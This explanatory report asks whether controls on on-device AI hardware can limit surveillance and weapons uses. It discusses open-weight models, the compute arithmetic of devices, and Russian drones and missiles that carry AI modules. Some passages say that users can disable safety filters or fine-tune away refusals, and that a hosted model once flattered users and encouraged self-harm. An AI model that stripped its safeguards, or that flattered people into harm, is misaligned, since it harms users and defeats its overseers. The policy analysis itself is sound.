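# Whether on-device AI hardware can be controlled to limit surveillance and weapons uses

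## On-device AI and the points where it can be controlled

On-device AI, also called local AI or edge AI, runs on hardware its user holds, such as a phone, camera, personal computer or drone, and does not need a remote server. In the more familiar arrangement, an app or website sends each request to a company's data centre and shows the reply. The company can monitor these requests and refuse some of them. It cannot do either when the model runs on someone else's machine, which makes on-device AI harder to keep out of weapons or mass surveillance.

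Firms mostly put AI on the device for practical reasons. *Bringing AI to the Edge*, in Communications of the ACM, lists faster responses, privacy, less reliance on unreliable connections, and avoiding the cost of running large models in the cloud. It describes a gateway that Duos Technologies builds over railway tracks. Its 97 cameras photograph trains passing at up to 125 miles per hour, and graphics chips on the site check the images for mechanical faults, so staff learn of a problem in less than a minute. Much of the same equipment would work for surveillance if the model were replaced with one that looks for faces or number plates.

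### Training, inference and weights

An AI model is a network of simple processing units joined by connections of different strengths, which are recorded as numbers called weights. Developers train the model by giving it many examples and letting an algorithm adjust the weights whenever the model gets something wrong, so the weights hold what the model has learned. Inference means using the trained model to produce an output from an input such as a photograph or a question.

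Training costs far more than inference. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of US dollars, and the first stage of training alone occupies tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. Inference needs only the weights and a machine with enough memory and speed to use them. People can therefore run models they could not have trained themselves, if someone gives them the weights.

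Many developers, including Meta, OpenAI and the Chinese firms DeepSeek and Alibaba, have published open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download and run. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) puts advanced open-weight models only several months behind the best closed ones. But the strongest open-weight models are large, and those that fit on a small device are weaker.

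"Open-weight" and "on-device" are different properties. Someone can download an open-weight model and run it on a rented cloud server. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) notes that this requires an account with the cloud company. Apple, by contrast, announced a language model of roughly 3 billion weights that runs on its phones, but it does not offer those weights for general download. Control is hardest when people run open-weight models on their own hardware.

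### What changes when the model runs locally

In June 2026 Anthropic switched off Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 for every customer. The US Commerce Department had told the company on 12 June that it needed a licence to export the models to any foreign person, and Anthropic could not verify each user's nationality in real time, according to *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026). The department later lifted the controls, and access began to return on 1 July, according to *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* (Stanciuc, 2026). *Anthropic Redeploys Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (Kanchwala) reports that the models came back with a new classifier, a program that screens what passes through the model, to block exploit attempts.

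Anthropic could do all this because the weights had stayed on servers it controlled. A person who runs a downloaded model has no account to suspend, and no provider logs their questions. The developer can publish a filter alongside the weights, but the user can trivially disable it, according to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026). Training a model to refuse harmful requests helps somewhat more because it changes the weights themselves. Users can undo that too by fine-tuning the model, which means training it a little further on examples they choose. Casper and colleagues count thousands of open-weight text models that people have fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards.

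Once a developer releases a model's weights, it permanently loses the ability to recall the model. In April 2025 OpenAI updated its hosted model GPT-4o, then went back to the earlier version after outside testers found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI could not have withdrawn its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b in the same way, and people were downloading that model more than 3 million times a month when Casper and colleagues wrote. A developer can publish a corrected version of an open-weight model, but *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) notes that the correction works only where downstream developers choose to adopt it.

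Sites that host models, such as Hugging Face, keep a little control after a model is published because they can take it down. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes such removals as a significant barrier to many casual misusers. Determined misusers can still find a copy that somebody saved or posted elsewhere.

### The classes of hardware

Phones are at the small end of on-device AI hardware. PrismML's *Announcing Bonsai 27B* presents a model in the 27-billion-weight class, compressed to 3.9 gigabytes so that it fits in the memory of an iPhone 17 Pro. Fitting in memory doesn't guarantee that the model can work for hours, and The Decoder's *bonsai 27b is a full open reasoning model* reports that the chip slowed slightly after a little over five minutes.

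A smart camera has an AI chip in its housing or in a nearby box, as at the Duos gateway. It usually runs a narrow model that recognises a few kinds of thing, which needs far less computing power than a conversational model. An edge module is a small, low-power computer that a manufacturer builds into another machine, and Nvidia's Jetson line is the usual example. These modules are light enough to carry in flight and can run on a battery, so they matter most for drones.

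Gaming PCs have a powerful graphics chip (GPU) that also suits AI. In August 2026 Meta published the weights of Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-weight model. It can run on a PC with a single consumer GPU, according to Nvidia, as cited in Campus Technology's *Meta Releases Muse Glimmer, an Open-Weight AI Model* (2026). Consumer GPUs are cheap by the standards of AI hardware. *OpenJarvis* (2026), a study of personal AI on local machines, gives an April 2026 retail price of $599 for a Radeon GPU that runs models of about 8 or 9 billion weights.

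Desktop AI computers look much like small PCs but have enough memory for bigger models. Hazy Research's *From Minions to OpenJarvis* (2026) describes Nvidia's DGX Spark, which has 128 gigabytes of memory, and *OpenJarvis* lists it at $4,699. A data-centre server costs far more. Solaiman and colleagues calculated in early 2025 that running DeepSeek v3 at home or in the office would take eight of Nvidia's H200 chips, at about $32,000 each. The chips alone would cost $256,000, more than fifty times the price of a DGX Spark. Few people would call such a server a "device", but a company or state that owns one can run models on it without the developer seeing how they are used, just as a phone's owner can.

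The boundaries between the classes move quickly. In *Small models, big threats*, Puri (2026) examined test scores for more than 5,000 open models and found that the model size needed for a given score had fallen about tenfold in a year. He warns that some developers tune their models to the tests, so the practical gain is probably smaller. Even so, a rule that assumes a phone can run only weak models will become outdated.

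### Three uses that raise different problems

"Can hardware controls limit harmful AI?" is really three questions, and there is no reason to expect one answer.

In weapons that carry AI, the model runs inside the drone or missile and helps find or follow a target, so it has to work without a connection to a server. Every weapon needs its own chip, which is usually lost with the weapon. An army that wants to fire ten thousand such drones therefore needs ten thousand chips, and must keep getting more to continue firing them. Limiting the supply of chips could restrict the use of these weapons, if the chips are scarce enough for the limit to be enforceable.

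A whole weapons development project may need only one copy of an AI model on one desktop machine. Rationing chips therefore does little to prevent this use, and more depends on what information the model can and will provide. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological or chemical weapons. A novice with a model's instructions may still lack the necessary pathogen, laboratory or practical skill, but the report says that nobody can yet assess well how much material barriers still hold novices back.

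Mass surveillance requires many cameras or phones, usually a database that connects what they record, and an organisation to act on the results. Such an organisation is hard to hide because it has budgets, contracts and staff. Local processing can aid surveillance, but it can also protect privacy. Raghubir Singh of the University of Bath told Communications of the ACM that patient data stays secure when a health centre analyses it on site and sends nothing to the cloud. A street camera that counts passers-by and keeps no pictures protects privacy in a similar way. A rule against AI chips in cameras could therefore lead cameras to send more footage to central servers.

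### Where a control can act

A designer can act at four points, and they come up in roughly the order of a product's life.

The first point of control is the **model**. Its developer decides what to train it on and whether to publish the weights. Tse and colleagues note that a developer can publish a closed model's weights at any time but cannot withdraw them afterwards. The developer can also try to make a published model resist misuse, and filtering dangerous material out of the training data looks like the most durable method so far. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that filtering can prevent harmful fine-tuning ten times more effectively than defences added after training, though it may also remove useful abilities. Casper and colleagues report that filtering works well for whole fields of science but poorly for narrower topics. They think that a user with enough data and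 effort can undo any model's safeguards.

The next point of control is the **sale**, when sellers can check their customers and governments can require a licence or forbid an export. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues for shifting attention to hardware because model weights are files that spread instantly, which makes them more like encryption than centrifuges. This is right about weights, but most on-device AI hardware is also unlike centrifuges. Centrifuges for enriching uranium are rare and have few lawful buyers, whereas shops sell phones and gaming PCs to anyone. The argument is strongest for data-centre servers and gets weaker as devices get smaller.

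The **chip** is the third place to act. A manufacturer can build in a hardware-enabled mechanism, a feature that reports, proves or limits how someone uses the chip. One kind is attestation, in which the device cryptographically signs a statement identifying itself and the software it runs. Another is location verification, which can estimate where a chip is from how long its replies take to reach servers at known locations. Manufacturers can build these mechanisms into new chips, but they can add them to chips already sold only if an update allows it.

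The last point of control is the **operator**, the police force, army, company or person who uses the device. A legislature can ban a use or require a warrant, licence or audit, whether the model runs locally or in the cloud. These rules work only if someone can identify the operator and the operator has to obey a court.

### Who the control is up against

Individuals and small groups buy their hardware in shops and download free models. They have little money and often little skill, but nobody is watching them. Tse and colleagues think that misuse of the largest open-weight models will come mainly from well-resourced actors, because serving and fine-tuning such models takes a lot of computing and expertise. Puri looks at models with fewer than 30 billion weights and finds that consumer hardware is enough for most of the harmful campaigns he studied. Which finding matters more to a designer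 depends on how good a model the misuse requires.

Companies can afford servers and engineers. They also have premises, bank accounts and customers, all of which a regulator can threaten. Some sell surveillance systems or drone parts, so a control on one company may reach many users.

States are the hardest adversaries to control. They can buy chips through front companies, and some can make their own. They write the laws that are supposed to bind their own police and armies. They may also be able to steal unpublished model weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites research that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the most capable attackers, although it reports no confirmed theft as of December 2025.

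### A test for any control

Few controls stop a use completely, so a control should also be judged by whether it delays the use, makes it more expensive, or reveals it to someone who can respond. Keeping the best models off users' machines, for example, mainly delays misuse. If open-weight models trail the best models by several months, this control delays an adversary with a server by about that long, and one with only a phone for longer. The delay is valuable only if defenders use the time. A chip that reports its location doesn't prevent misuse by itself, but it may show an exporter that a shipment has been diverted.

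The answer also depends on what the adversary would do otherwise. Withholding one model achieves little if an equally good one is already free to download. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls the added danger of a release its "marginal risk" and warns that small increases in risk, each acceptable alone, can add up to a large one.

Controls can also burden lawful users, and Puri tried to measure that burden for one control, a cap on computing power. He took past cases of disinformation, targeted phishing, voice-cloning fraud and deepfakes, and simulated the computing an attacker would need to repeat them with small models. Ten V100s, an older Nvidia chip, would cover even his upper estimates, for "mere thousands of dollars on eBay". He did the same for five lawful jobs, including object recognition in self-driving cars, protein structure prediction and transcription for call centres.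 Each needed more computing than any of the attacks, so a cap low enough to stop the attackers would also block all five lawful jobs. Puri admits that nobody has fully proved that models this small could carry out the attacks. His cases are also limited to fraud and propaganda, so his figures don't apply directly to drones or cameras. Anyone proposing a cap for those would have to make the same comparison.

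A control that let providers see how everyone uses local models would also expose dissidents who run them for privacy. In the Journal of Democracy's *Why Open-Weight AI Models Are Critical for Freedom*, Alex Gladstein, who trains activists to use AI with the Human Rights Foundation, argues that a dissident who plans a protest with a hosted model risks having her questions reach the authorities, because governments can ask the provider for them. She would run a model locally because it needs no account and leaves the provider no log. Gladstein is an advocate, and he concedes that phone-sized models are still too weak for the assistants activists need.

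## Working out what a device can run

What a device can run depends mostly on how much memory it has and how quickly it can read that memory. For models that process images, the chip's arithmetic speed also matters. Manufacturers publish most of these numbers, so anyone proposing a control can do the calculations below in a few minutes. The results are upper limits, and real devices fall short of them.

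### Memory

The device needs room for the model's weights, which spec sheets call parameters. Multiply the number of weights by the bits that store each one, then divide by eight to turn bits into bytes:

memory in gigabytes = billions of weights × bits per weight ÷ 8

Many developers publish their models at 16 bits per weight. People who run models at home usually shrink them by quantization, which stores each weight in fewer bits, commonly 4. At 4 bits, a 4-billion-weight model takes 2 gigabytes, a 32-billion-weight model takes 16, and a trillion-weight model takes 500.

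Shrinking a model this way lowers its quality somewhat. *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* (2026), an article on Hugging Face, estimates that reducing weights to 4 bits usually lowers a model's score by 1 to 3 points on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several tests. The best laptop model at the time scored 47. Some developers use far fewer than 4 bits. PrismML's phone model stores 27 billion weights in 3.9 gigabytes, or about 1.2 bits per weight.

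The device also needs working space. In *Frontier AI performance becomes accessible on consumer hardware within a year* (2025), Venkat Somala and Luke Emberson of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated how much memory models need on gaming GPUs. They allow 0.54 bytes per weight, a little over 4 bits, because real files are slightly larger than the number of weights times 4 bits. They add about 2 gigabytes for supporting software and about 7 gigabytes for the cache, which stores intermediate results for the text so far, assumed to be 8,000 tokens (words or parts of words) long. On these assumptions, Nvidia's RTX 5090, a top gaming card with 32 gigabytes of memory, can hold a model of about 40 billion weights.

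The cache, which is easy to forget, grows with the length of the text. Somala and Emberson note that models that reason at length can average 20,000 tokens per answer, which would require a cache of about 16 gigabytes. A 32-billion-weight model would then need about 35 gigabytes in all, so it fits on an RTX 5090 only for short jobs. Developers can shrink the cache, but a designer should still ask how long the job is before deciding what a card can do.

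Part of a model can also sit in the computer's ordinary memory, outside the graphics card. Local Model Watch's *DeepSeek-V4.1-FlashをRTX 4090 1枚で実行* (2026) describes how Axel Labs ran a 748-billion-weight model on a PC with a single RTX 4090, which has only 24 gigabytes of its own, by adding a large amount of ordinary memory. Epoch AI warns that this technique usually makes a model much slower. Even so, a rule based only on graphics card memory would miss some machines that can run large models.

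### Text speed

A language model writes one token at a time, and for each token the chip has to read every weight that the model uses. The speed at which a chip reads its memory, called bandwidth, therefore sets a ceiling:

tokens per second = bandwidth ÷ gigabytes of weights read per token

*Local Inference*, a chapter by the AI hosting company Baseten, lists the RTX 5090's memory bandwidth as 1,792 gigabytes per second. Dividing that by the 32-billion-weight model's 16 gigabytes gives 112 tokens per second, far faster than people read.

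The formula agrees reasonably well with reported speeds. *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* reports 8 to 12 tokens per second for a 70-billion-weight model on an Apple laptop with a bandwidth of 546 gigabytes per second. The model reads about 40 gigabytes per token, so the formula gives a ceiling of just under 14 tokens per second.

Many newer models are "mixtures of experts", which contain many sub-networks but use only a few for each token. All the weights still have to fit in memory, but only the active ones affect speed. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b has 117 billion weights, of which 5.1 billion are active, and it generates 40 to 60 tokens per second on the same laptop. That is much faster than the 70-billion-weight model but less than a third of the formula's maximum, so the formula gives only a loose upper limit for these models.

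### Four devices

Nvidia publishes the memory and bandwidth of its Jetson edge modules. Phone makers seldom publish bandwidth, so the phone figures in this table are assumptions typical of a recent expensive phone: 12 gigabytes of memory and a 64-bit connection that makes 9,600 million transfers per second, which gives a bandwidth of about 77 gigabytes per second. The last two columns give the upper limit in tokens per second at 4 bits per weight, for models that use all their weights for each token.

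| Device | Memory | Bandwidth | 4-billion-weight model | 32-billion-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phone (assumed) | 12 GB | 77 GB/s | 38 | does not fit |
| Jetson Orin Nano Super | 8 GB | 102 GB/s | 51 | does not fit |
| Jetson AGX Thor | 128 GB | 273 GB/s | 136 | 17 |
| RTX 5090 | 32 GB | 1,792 GB/s | 896 | 112 |

None of the four devices can hold the trillion-weight model, which needs almost four times Thor's memory. Thor has more memory than the gaming card but reads it much more slowly, so it suits bigger models at a slower pace.

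The devices also differ in power use and price. The Orin Nano Super draws 7 to 25 watts, and Thor draws 40 to 130. Nvidia has listed the Orin Nano Super kit at $249. Epoch AI puts the RTX 5090's 2025 price at under $2,500, and Baseten puts the price of a full computer built around one at $5,000.

The phone's figure is the least reliable because the operating system and other apps share the phone's memory, and the chip slows as it heats up. Baseten puts the practical limit at one or two billion weights, even for the most expensive phones. The investor Tunguz disagrees in *Pocket Power* (2026), saying that Google's Gemma 4 E4B runs entirely on a phone and matches GPT-4o, a leading model of 2024. A phone can probably run a 4-billion-weight model well enough for short answers, but not for hours of continuous work.

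### Vision

For image models, the first limit is usually the chip's arithmetic speed. An analyst can estimate whether a chip is fast enough by multiplying the operations needed for one frame by the frames per second, then comparing the result with the chip's speed in TOPS (trillions of operations per second).

Advertised speeds, given in trillions of operations per second (TOPS), often need correcting. Chipmakers often quote speed "with sparsity", which assumes that half the weights are zeros in a regular pattern the chip can skip. Most models lack that pattern, so the realistic figure is half. Nvidia labels Thor's 2,070 TOPS as sparse and 4-bit. Halving that once for sparsity, and again because detectors commonly run at 8 bits, leaves a little over 500. Nvidia lists 67 TOPS for the Orin Nano Super with no such label. It is safer to assume that this figure is also sparse and to count on about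 33.

An object detector draws boxes around things such as people and cars. The smallest model in the widely used YOLOv8 family needs roughly 9 billion operations for an image of 640 by 640 pixels. At 30 frames per second that comes to 0.27 TOPS, which is about 1% of the Orin Nano Super's capacity, or less than half a percent if the 67 TOPS figure needs no correction. Chips rarely reach their rated speed, and finding small or distant objects takes a higher-resolution image. A full high-definition frame has about five times as many pixels and needs about five times as much computation, which still leaves most of the chip idle.

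The same $249 kit can decode 11 high-definition video streams at 30 frames per second. Running the small detector on all 11 would use about 9% of the kit's corrected arithmetic speed, so video decoding would limit the number of streams long before arithmetic speed did.

A cap on arithmetic speed therefore can't do much to limit detection. The cap would have to be below about 0.3 TOPS to stop a device from running detection on even one camera, and Nvidia's older Jetson Xavier NX already delivers up to 21 TOPS on as little as 10 watts. Arithmetic speed is also a poor guide to how well a device runs language models, because their speed depends so much on memory, which the US export score, total processing performance (TPP), leaves out.

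### How far behind local models are

Somala and Emberson found that the best open models that fit on a single gaming GPU trail the best models in the cloud by 6 to 12 months. They limited model size to 28 billion weights for the RTX 4090 and 40 billion for the newer 5090, and selected the best open models within those limits. They fitted one trend line to those models' scores over time and another to the scores of the best models of any kind, and took the average distance between the lines.

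They did this for four measures. The lag was 7.4 months on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, and 7.3 months on MMLU-Pro, which tests broad knowledge and reasoning. It was 6.3 months on the Artificial Analysis index, but that index includes the other two tests, so it adds little independent evidence. On LM Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers, the lag was 12.4 months.

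Epoch AI cautions that developers are more likely to tune small open models to particular benchmarks, so the lag in real use may be longer than benchmarks suggest. The LM Arena result supports this, since voters bring their own questions. A smaller problem is that most of the scores for small models come from Artificial Analysis, which tests full-precision models, according to *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop*. A 4-bit copy on a gaming card would do slightly worse.

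Later evidence about single devices is patchier. *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* found that the index score of the best open model able to run on a 128-gigabyte MacBook Pro rose from 10 in May 2024 to 47 in May 2026. Tunguz puts the lag at 3 to 4 months for laptops and 23 months for phones. Ahmad Osman, who founded a company that works on local AI, forecasts in *The Desktop Frontier* (2026) that a single RTX 5090 will match GLM-5.2, a leading Chinese open-weight model of June 2026, in roughly 18 months. Osman is an enthusiast, but even his forecast implies a longer lag than Epoch AI's, because GLM-5.2 was already months behind the best closed models at release.

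### Open-weight models of any size

Most published figures on how far behind open models are describe the best open-weight models of any size, which usually need a server. Local Model Watch's *MiniMax-M4* (2026) reports on an open-weight model, announced in December 2026, that has 2.74 trillion weights, 66 billion of them active. At 4 bits per weight it would take up 1,370 gigabytes, more than forty times the memory of an RTX 5090, so hardly anyone owns a machine that can run it.

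For these large models, Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson of Epoch AI found that the best open-weight model lagged the leading model by an average of four months between January and May 2026. For each day, they took the best open-weight model and looked for the last date on which the leading model was not significantly better. When they required the open model to have the higher score outright, the lag was six months. An earlier Epoch AI estimate, covering 2023 to October 2025, was three months. Edwards and Emberson think their method may understate the gap, partly because companies don't always release their most capable models.

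The lag looks longer on tests that developers can't see in advance. *how far behind are open models*, a LessWrong analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of 4 to 6 months on public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months on private ones. Faulty set-ups at the companies that host open models for testing can lower scores, which may explain some of the difference. But the more obvious explanation is that developers tune their models to public tests, so a designer has reason to distrust the shortest estimates.

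Cyber attack skills have been studied most closely. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro were 4 to 7 months behind the frontier, compared with a lag of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. GLM-5.2 was four months behind on short tasks that test one skill and nearly seven months behind on a simulated 32-step attack, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI treats the second result as weaker evidence because it has fewer tests of that kind. By October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the cyber lag at 6 to 7 months, with GLM-5.3 as the best open-weight model.

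Open models that trail closed ones by only a few months can still be much less capable. In April 2026, AISI saw some of the biggest jumps in ability it had recorded, from the closed models Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, and it warns that its result doesn't predict whether open models will repeat them. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model for cyber work when it came out, but "significantly less capable" than the strongest closed American models.

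### What stays in the data centre

Much everyday use of AI no longer needs a data centre. *Intelligence per Watt* (2025) tested more than 20 local models on a million real chat and reasoning questions, and the models successfully answered 88.7% of them. Each was a single question with a single answer, which is the easiest case for a small machine.

The largest models mostly stay on servers because of their size, but a person with $10,000 can get close to running one, slowly and for one user. Baseten lists an Apple desktop computer with 512 gigabytes of memory at that price. A trillion-weight model stored at exactly 4 bits per weight would take up 500 gigabytes, leaving 12 for everything else. At Epoch AI's more realistic 0.54 bytes per weight, the model would be too large unless it were compressed slightly more. Reading all 500 gigabytes for each token would limit the machine to fewer than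 two tokens per second, but if only 32 billion weights were active, the limit would be about 50.

Running many agents at once is harder, because each needs its own cache. An agent is a model that works through a task by itself, using tools such as a web browser. On Epoch AI's assumptions, an RTX 5090 loaded with a 32-billion-weight model has room for one agent with an 8,000-token context, and Thor has room for about fifteen. A data centre can run thousands of agents by adding servers. It also uses each chip more efficiently, because it can read the weights once to serve many requests. *Intelligence per Watt* found that Nvidia's B200 data-centre chip delivered 1.4 times as much accuracy per watt as an Apple laptop chip running the same models.

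Long tasks strain a local machine because the text the model has to process keeps growing. *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* reports that on Apple's laptops, writing speed falls by 30 to 50% past about 10,000 tokens, and the larger models become barely usable past 64,000. A patient user can tolerate the slowdown, but the job stops if the machine runs out of memory.

No single device can serve millions of people. Fireworks, a company that hosts open models, processes more than 40 trillion tokens per day, according to Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* That is about 460 million per second. Much of this will be text that the models read, which they do faster than they write, but a gaming card that writes 112 tokens per second would still be far too slow. An operator who wants a language model to read a whole country's messages would need a data centre or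 a very large number of devices.

### Whether the gap will close

Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, argue that cheap models will approach the best ones even if the leading companies keep outspending everyone. They start from a scaling law, an observed relation between the computing used to train a model and its loss, which measures how badly it predicts text:

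loss = 1070 × C^(−0.155) + 1.7

Here C is the number of arithmetic operations in training, and 1.7 is the part of the loss that no amount of computing removes. Ten times as much computing removes only about 30% of the rest.

If a developer always spends $1,000 on training and a company multiplies its spending by 3.6 each year, both still gain from cheaper chips and better algorithms. The paper puts the yearly gain at 1.4 times from chips and 2.8 times from algorithms, so the small developer's effective computing grows about fourfold a year and the company's about fourteenfold. The company pulls ahead at first, but its loss soon nears the floor and has little room left to fall, while the small developer's loss keeps falling towards the same floor. With the paper's values, the difference in loss peaks at about 0.20 after a little over three years, then falls to about 0.09 after ten years and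 0.01 after twenty.

People who only run models should catch up sooner. Gundlach and colleagues assume that the effective size of the model someone can run on a fixed budget per token grows ninefold each year, until they can run the largest model that exists.

This second argument fits devices badly. A budget in dollars can buy a small share of a server's time, but a phone's owner can't add a server's memory to the phone. The most memory Apple offered in a MacBook Pro stayed at 128 gigabytes from 2024 to 2026, and bandwidth grew by only about half, so nearly all the improvement in AI performance on those laptops had to come from better models. Laptop scores rose quickly, but frontier models also improved over those two years, so the higher scores don't show that the gap between laptops and the frontier shrank.

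A small difference in loss may not mean a small difference in ability. Gundlach and colleagues find that the big developer's advantage lasts longer on tasks with many steps, where one failure ruins the whole task. Suppose one model gets each step right 99% of the time and another 95%. Over 32 steps, the first finishes about 72% of the time and the second about 19%. The problem may be worse in contests, since an opponent can look for situations that the weaker model handles badly. Gundlach and colleagues are also uncertain whether their analysis holds for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error and can go beyond imitating human text. This is a serious limit on the argument, because leading developers now rely heavily on reinforcement learning.

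The evidence so far doesn't settle whether the gap with the best models is shrinking. Gundlach and colleagues found that models within a fixed price range were converging on the best ones, but when they used the number of weights as a rough stand-in for training computing, the gap looked constant or growing. They call the data inconclusive. Cloutier and colleagues, at the research firm SemiAnalysis, found that open models take about half as long to catch up in each new era. Open models needed 8.5 months to match the first reasoning model, o1-preview, and 4.8 months to pass Claude Opus 4.5, which the firm counts as the start of the era of agents. But *How far behind are open models* reports that the gap has been growing since January 2025. These two findings can both be right, because SemiAnalysis measures how long open models take to reach the first closed model of an era, while the other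 study measures how long they take to reach each new level. Both studies also track large open-weight models rather than "meek" ones.

For someone designing a control, the size of the gap between on-device and data-centre models matters most where two sides compete, as in cyber attack and defence. But many harmful uses need only a fixed level of ability. Once a model on a cheap device can recognise a face or follow a vehicle well enough, a better model in a data centre doesn't take that ability away. Gundlach and colleagues use the term "governance window" for the period when only large organisations have a given ability and rules can target them. For small object detectors, that period has already ended.

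## What drones and missiles do with on-board AI

Armies put AI inside weapons mainly because an enemy can cut the link between a drone and its pilot. Usually, a camera on the drone sends video to a pilot who steers by radio, an arrangement called first-person view (FPV). Jammers can drown out both that link and satellite positioning signals with noise. Jakub Jajcay, a Slovak volunteer who spent six months with a Ukrainian drone team, wrote that standard FPV drones are "highly susceptible to electronic-warfare jamming", according to Trench Art's *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere* (2026).

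A drone's response to jamming depends on its programming. *Electronic warfare in Ukraine, explained* (Laichter and Moroziuk, 2026) describes a Ukrainian unit facing Russian drones that, when jammed, turned back to the last place with a stable signal. The unit switched its jammer on and off, which kept a drone circling until it ran out of fuel. The unit also sent false commands that appeared to come from the operator, a technique called spoofing, which made some drones disconnect and fall to the ground. Neither method works on a drone that takes no commands in flight.

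Armies have other motives for using on-board AI. Kramer reports in *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*, a New York Times investigation, that drone pilots have themselves become prime targets. Stepanenko (2025) adds in *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* that both armies want to depend less on human operators.

### Four jobs for the on-board computer

The oldest use is navigation without satellites. A camera photographs the ground, and the computer compares the pictures with stored images of known places. American Tomahawk missiles did this in the 1980s, according to Molfar Intelligence Institute's *Автономна далекобійна зброя РФ*, a Ukrainian study of autonomous Russian weapons. Russia's Kh-101 cruise missile does it with an Intel i386, a 1985 chip design, in a unit weighing about 20 kilograms. Newer Russian drones use a board the size of a credit card,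 similar to the hobbyist Raspberry Pi 4. Such a board costs about $100, according to Kryzhanivska (2026) in *Ukraine Drone Brief*.

Terminal guidance means steering a weapon at the end of its flight using its own sensors. In the common version, a pilot marks a target on the video and the software keeps the drone on course for it, even if the target moves. This helps because the radio link tends to fail near the target, where jammers and terrain can disrupt the signal. Molfar Intelligence Institute says that boards of the same cheap class are enough for terminal guidance.

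Recognising targets takes more computing because the software has to find objects in the picture and sort them into categories, such as "military truck". Molfar associates this job with more expensive modules such as Nvidia's Jetson Orin, which are still ordinary civilian products.

Choosing a target needs hardly any extra hardware. Once the software can identify the trucks in view, it can either wait for a person to approve a target or attack one without approval. Molfar concludes that there is no technical barrier between the two. This makes chip controls harder to design, because the chip does nearly the same work in both cases.

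The military difference is large, though. Without a link to a pilot, a long-range drone can normally hit only places whose coordinates its operators already know. If it can recognise and choose targets, it can also search an area for moving vehicles and attack them.

### The V2U and the Shahed MS001

In June 2025, Ukraine's military intelligence agency described the V2U, a small winged attack drone that Russia was then using on the Sumy front in north-eastern Ukraine. The agency said the drone's key feature was its ability to "autonomously search for and select targets using artificial intelligence" (quoted in Hubina, 2025, *Ukrainian intelligence reveals components of new Russian AI-powered drone*). The drone's computer was a Chinese-made Leetop unit built around a Jetson Orin.

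The agency was more certain about the drone's parts than about how it behaved. *The GUR showed off a new Russian V2U drone with AI* reports that the agency found only one GPS module, which "probably" meant that the Russians had given up on satellite navigation.

Accounts also conflict on whether a person could fly the V2U. UNITED24 Media reported a manual mode that worked through a Ukrainian mobile SIM card, and Militarnyi's *Unboxing the V2U AI Drone* described a two-way mobile data link. But *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, a 2026 report from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites Ukrainian analysis that found no parts for operator control. CSIS concludes that Russia has "likely" used a fully autonomous drone in combat. It also cites Ukrainian observations of the drones' behaviour, including groups of V2Us that seemed to coordinate by markings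 painted on the aircraft. Russia may have built more than one version. The V2U is good evidence that Russia puts capable computers in small drones, but the conflicting accounts make it weaker evidence that nobody was supervising them.

The evidence for the Shahed MS001 is thinner. It comes from a LinkedIn post by a Ukrainian major general, Vladyslav Klochkov, which Tom's Hardware's *Russia allegedly field-testing deadly next-gen AI drone powered by Nvidia Jetson Orin* reported in 2025. Klochkov said that this upgraded Iranian-designed drone carried a Jetson Orin and a thermal imager, and picked the most valuable target without outside commands. He also listed a radio modem among its parts, so the drone could at least exchange data in flight. He was arguing for faster Ukrainian weapons development, which gave him a reason to stress the threat. Frontliner's *How Russia's approach to using AI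 in the war against Ukraine* dates the first confirmed combat use of a Shahed with a camera and an AI module to 19 June 2025, and that drone also had radio control.

### The S-71M missile

On 12 August 2026, Defence Intelligence of Ukraine's *War&Sanctions* (2026) reported a Jetson Orin module in Russia's new S-71M Monochrome, a cruise missile launched from aircraft. The agency said only that the module "may indicate" the use of AI.

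HotHardware's *NVIDIA Responds After AI Chip Found Inside Russian Stealth Missile* identifies the module as an Orin NX with 16 gigabytes of memory and says that it probably processes images from a Chinese Honpho camera to detect targets and guide the missile to impact. This account of its use is doubtful because Defence Intelligence of Ukraine lists that camera as a part of the Geran-4, a jet-powered drone. The module could just as well be matching terrain photographs.

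Reports also differ on when the module was made. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) gives March 2025, while HotHardware gives October 2025. Both dates are well after Western countries restricted such exports to Russia.

### The drones over Zaporizhzhia

The best-documented case of a weapon choosing its own target comes from Zaporizhzhia, a city in south-eastern Ukraine. Ukrainian officials say Russia had been testing self-targeting drones there since May 2026. On 6 July a Molniya, a cheap fixed-wing drone, crashed into a wall near a petrol station and exploded. It killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, and two men, Oleksii Svirin and Roman Karpii.

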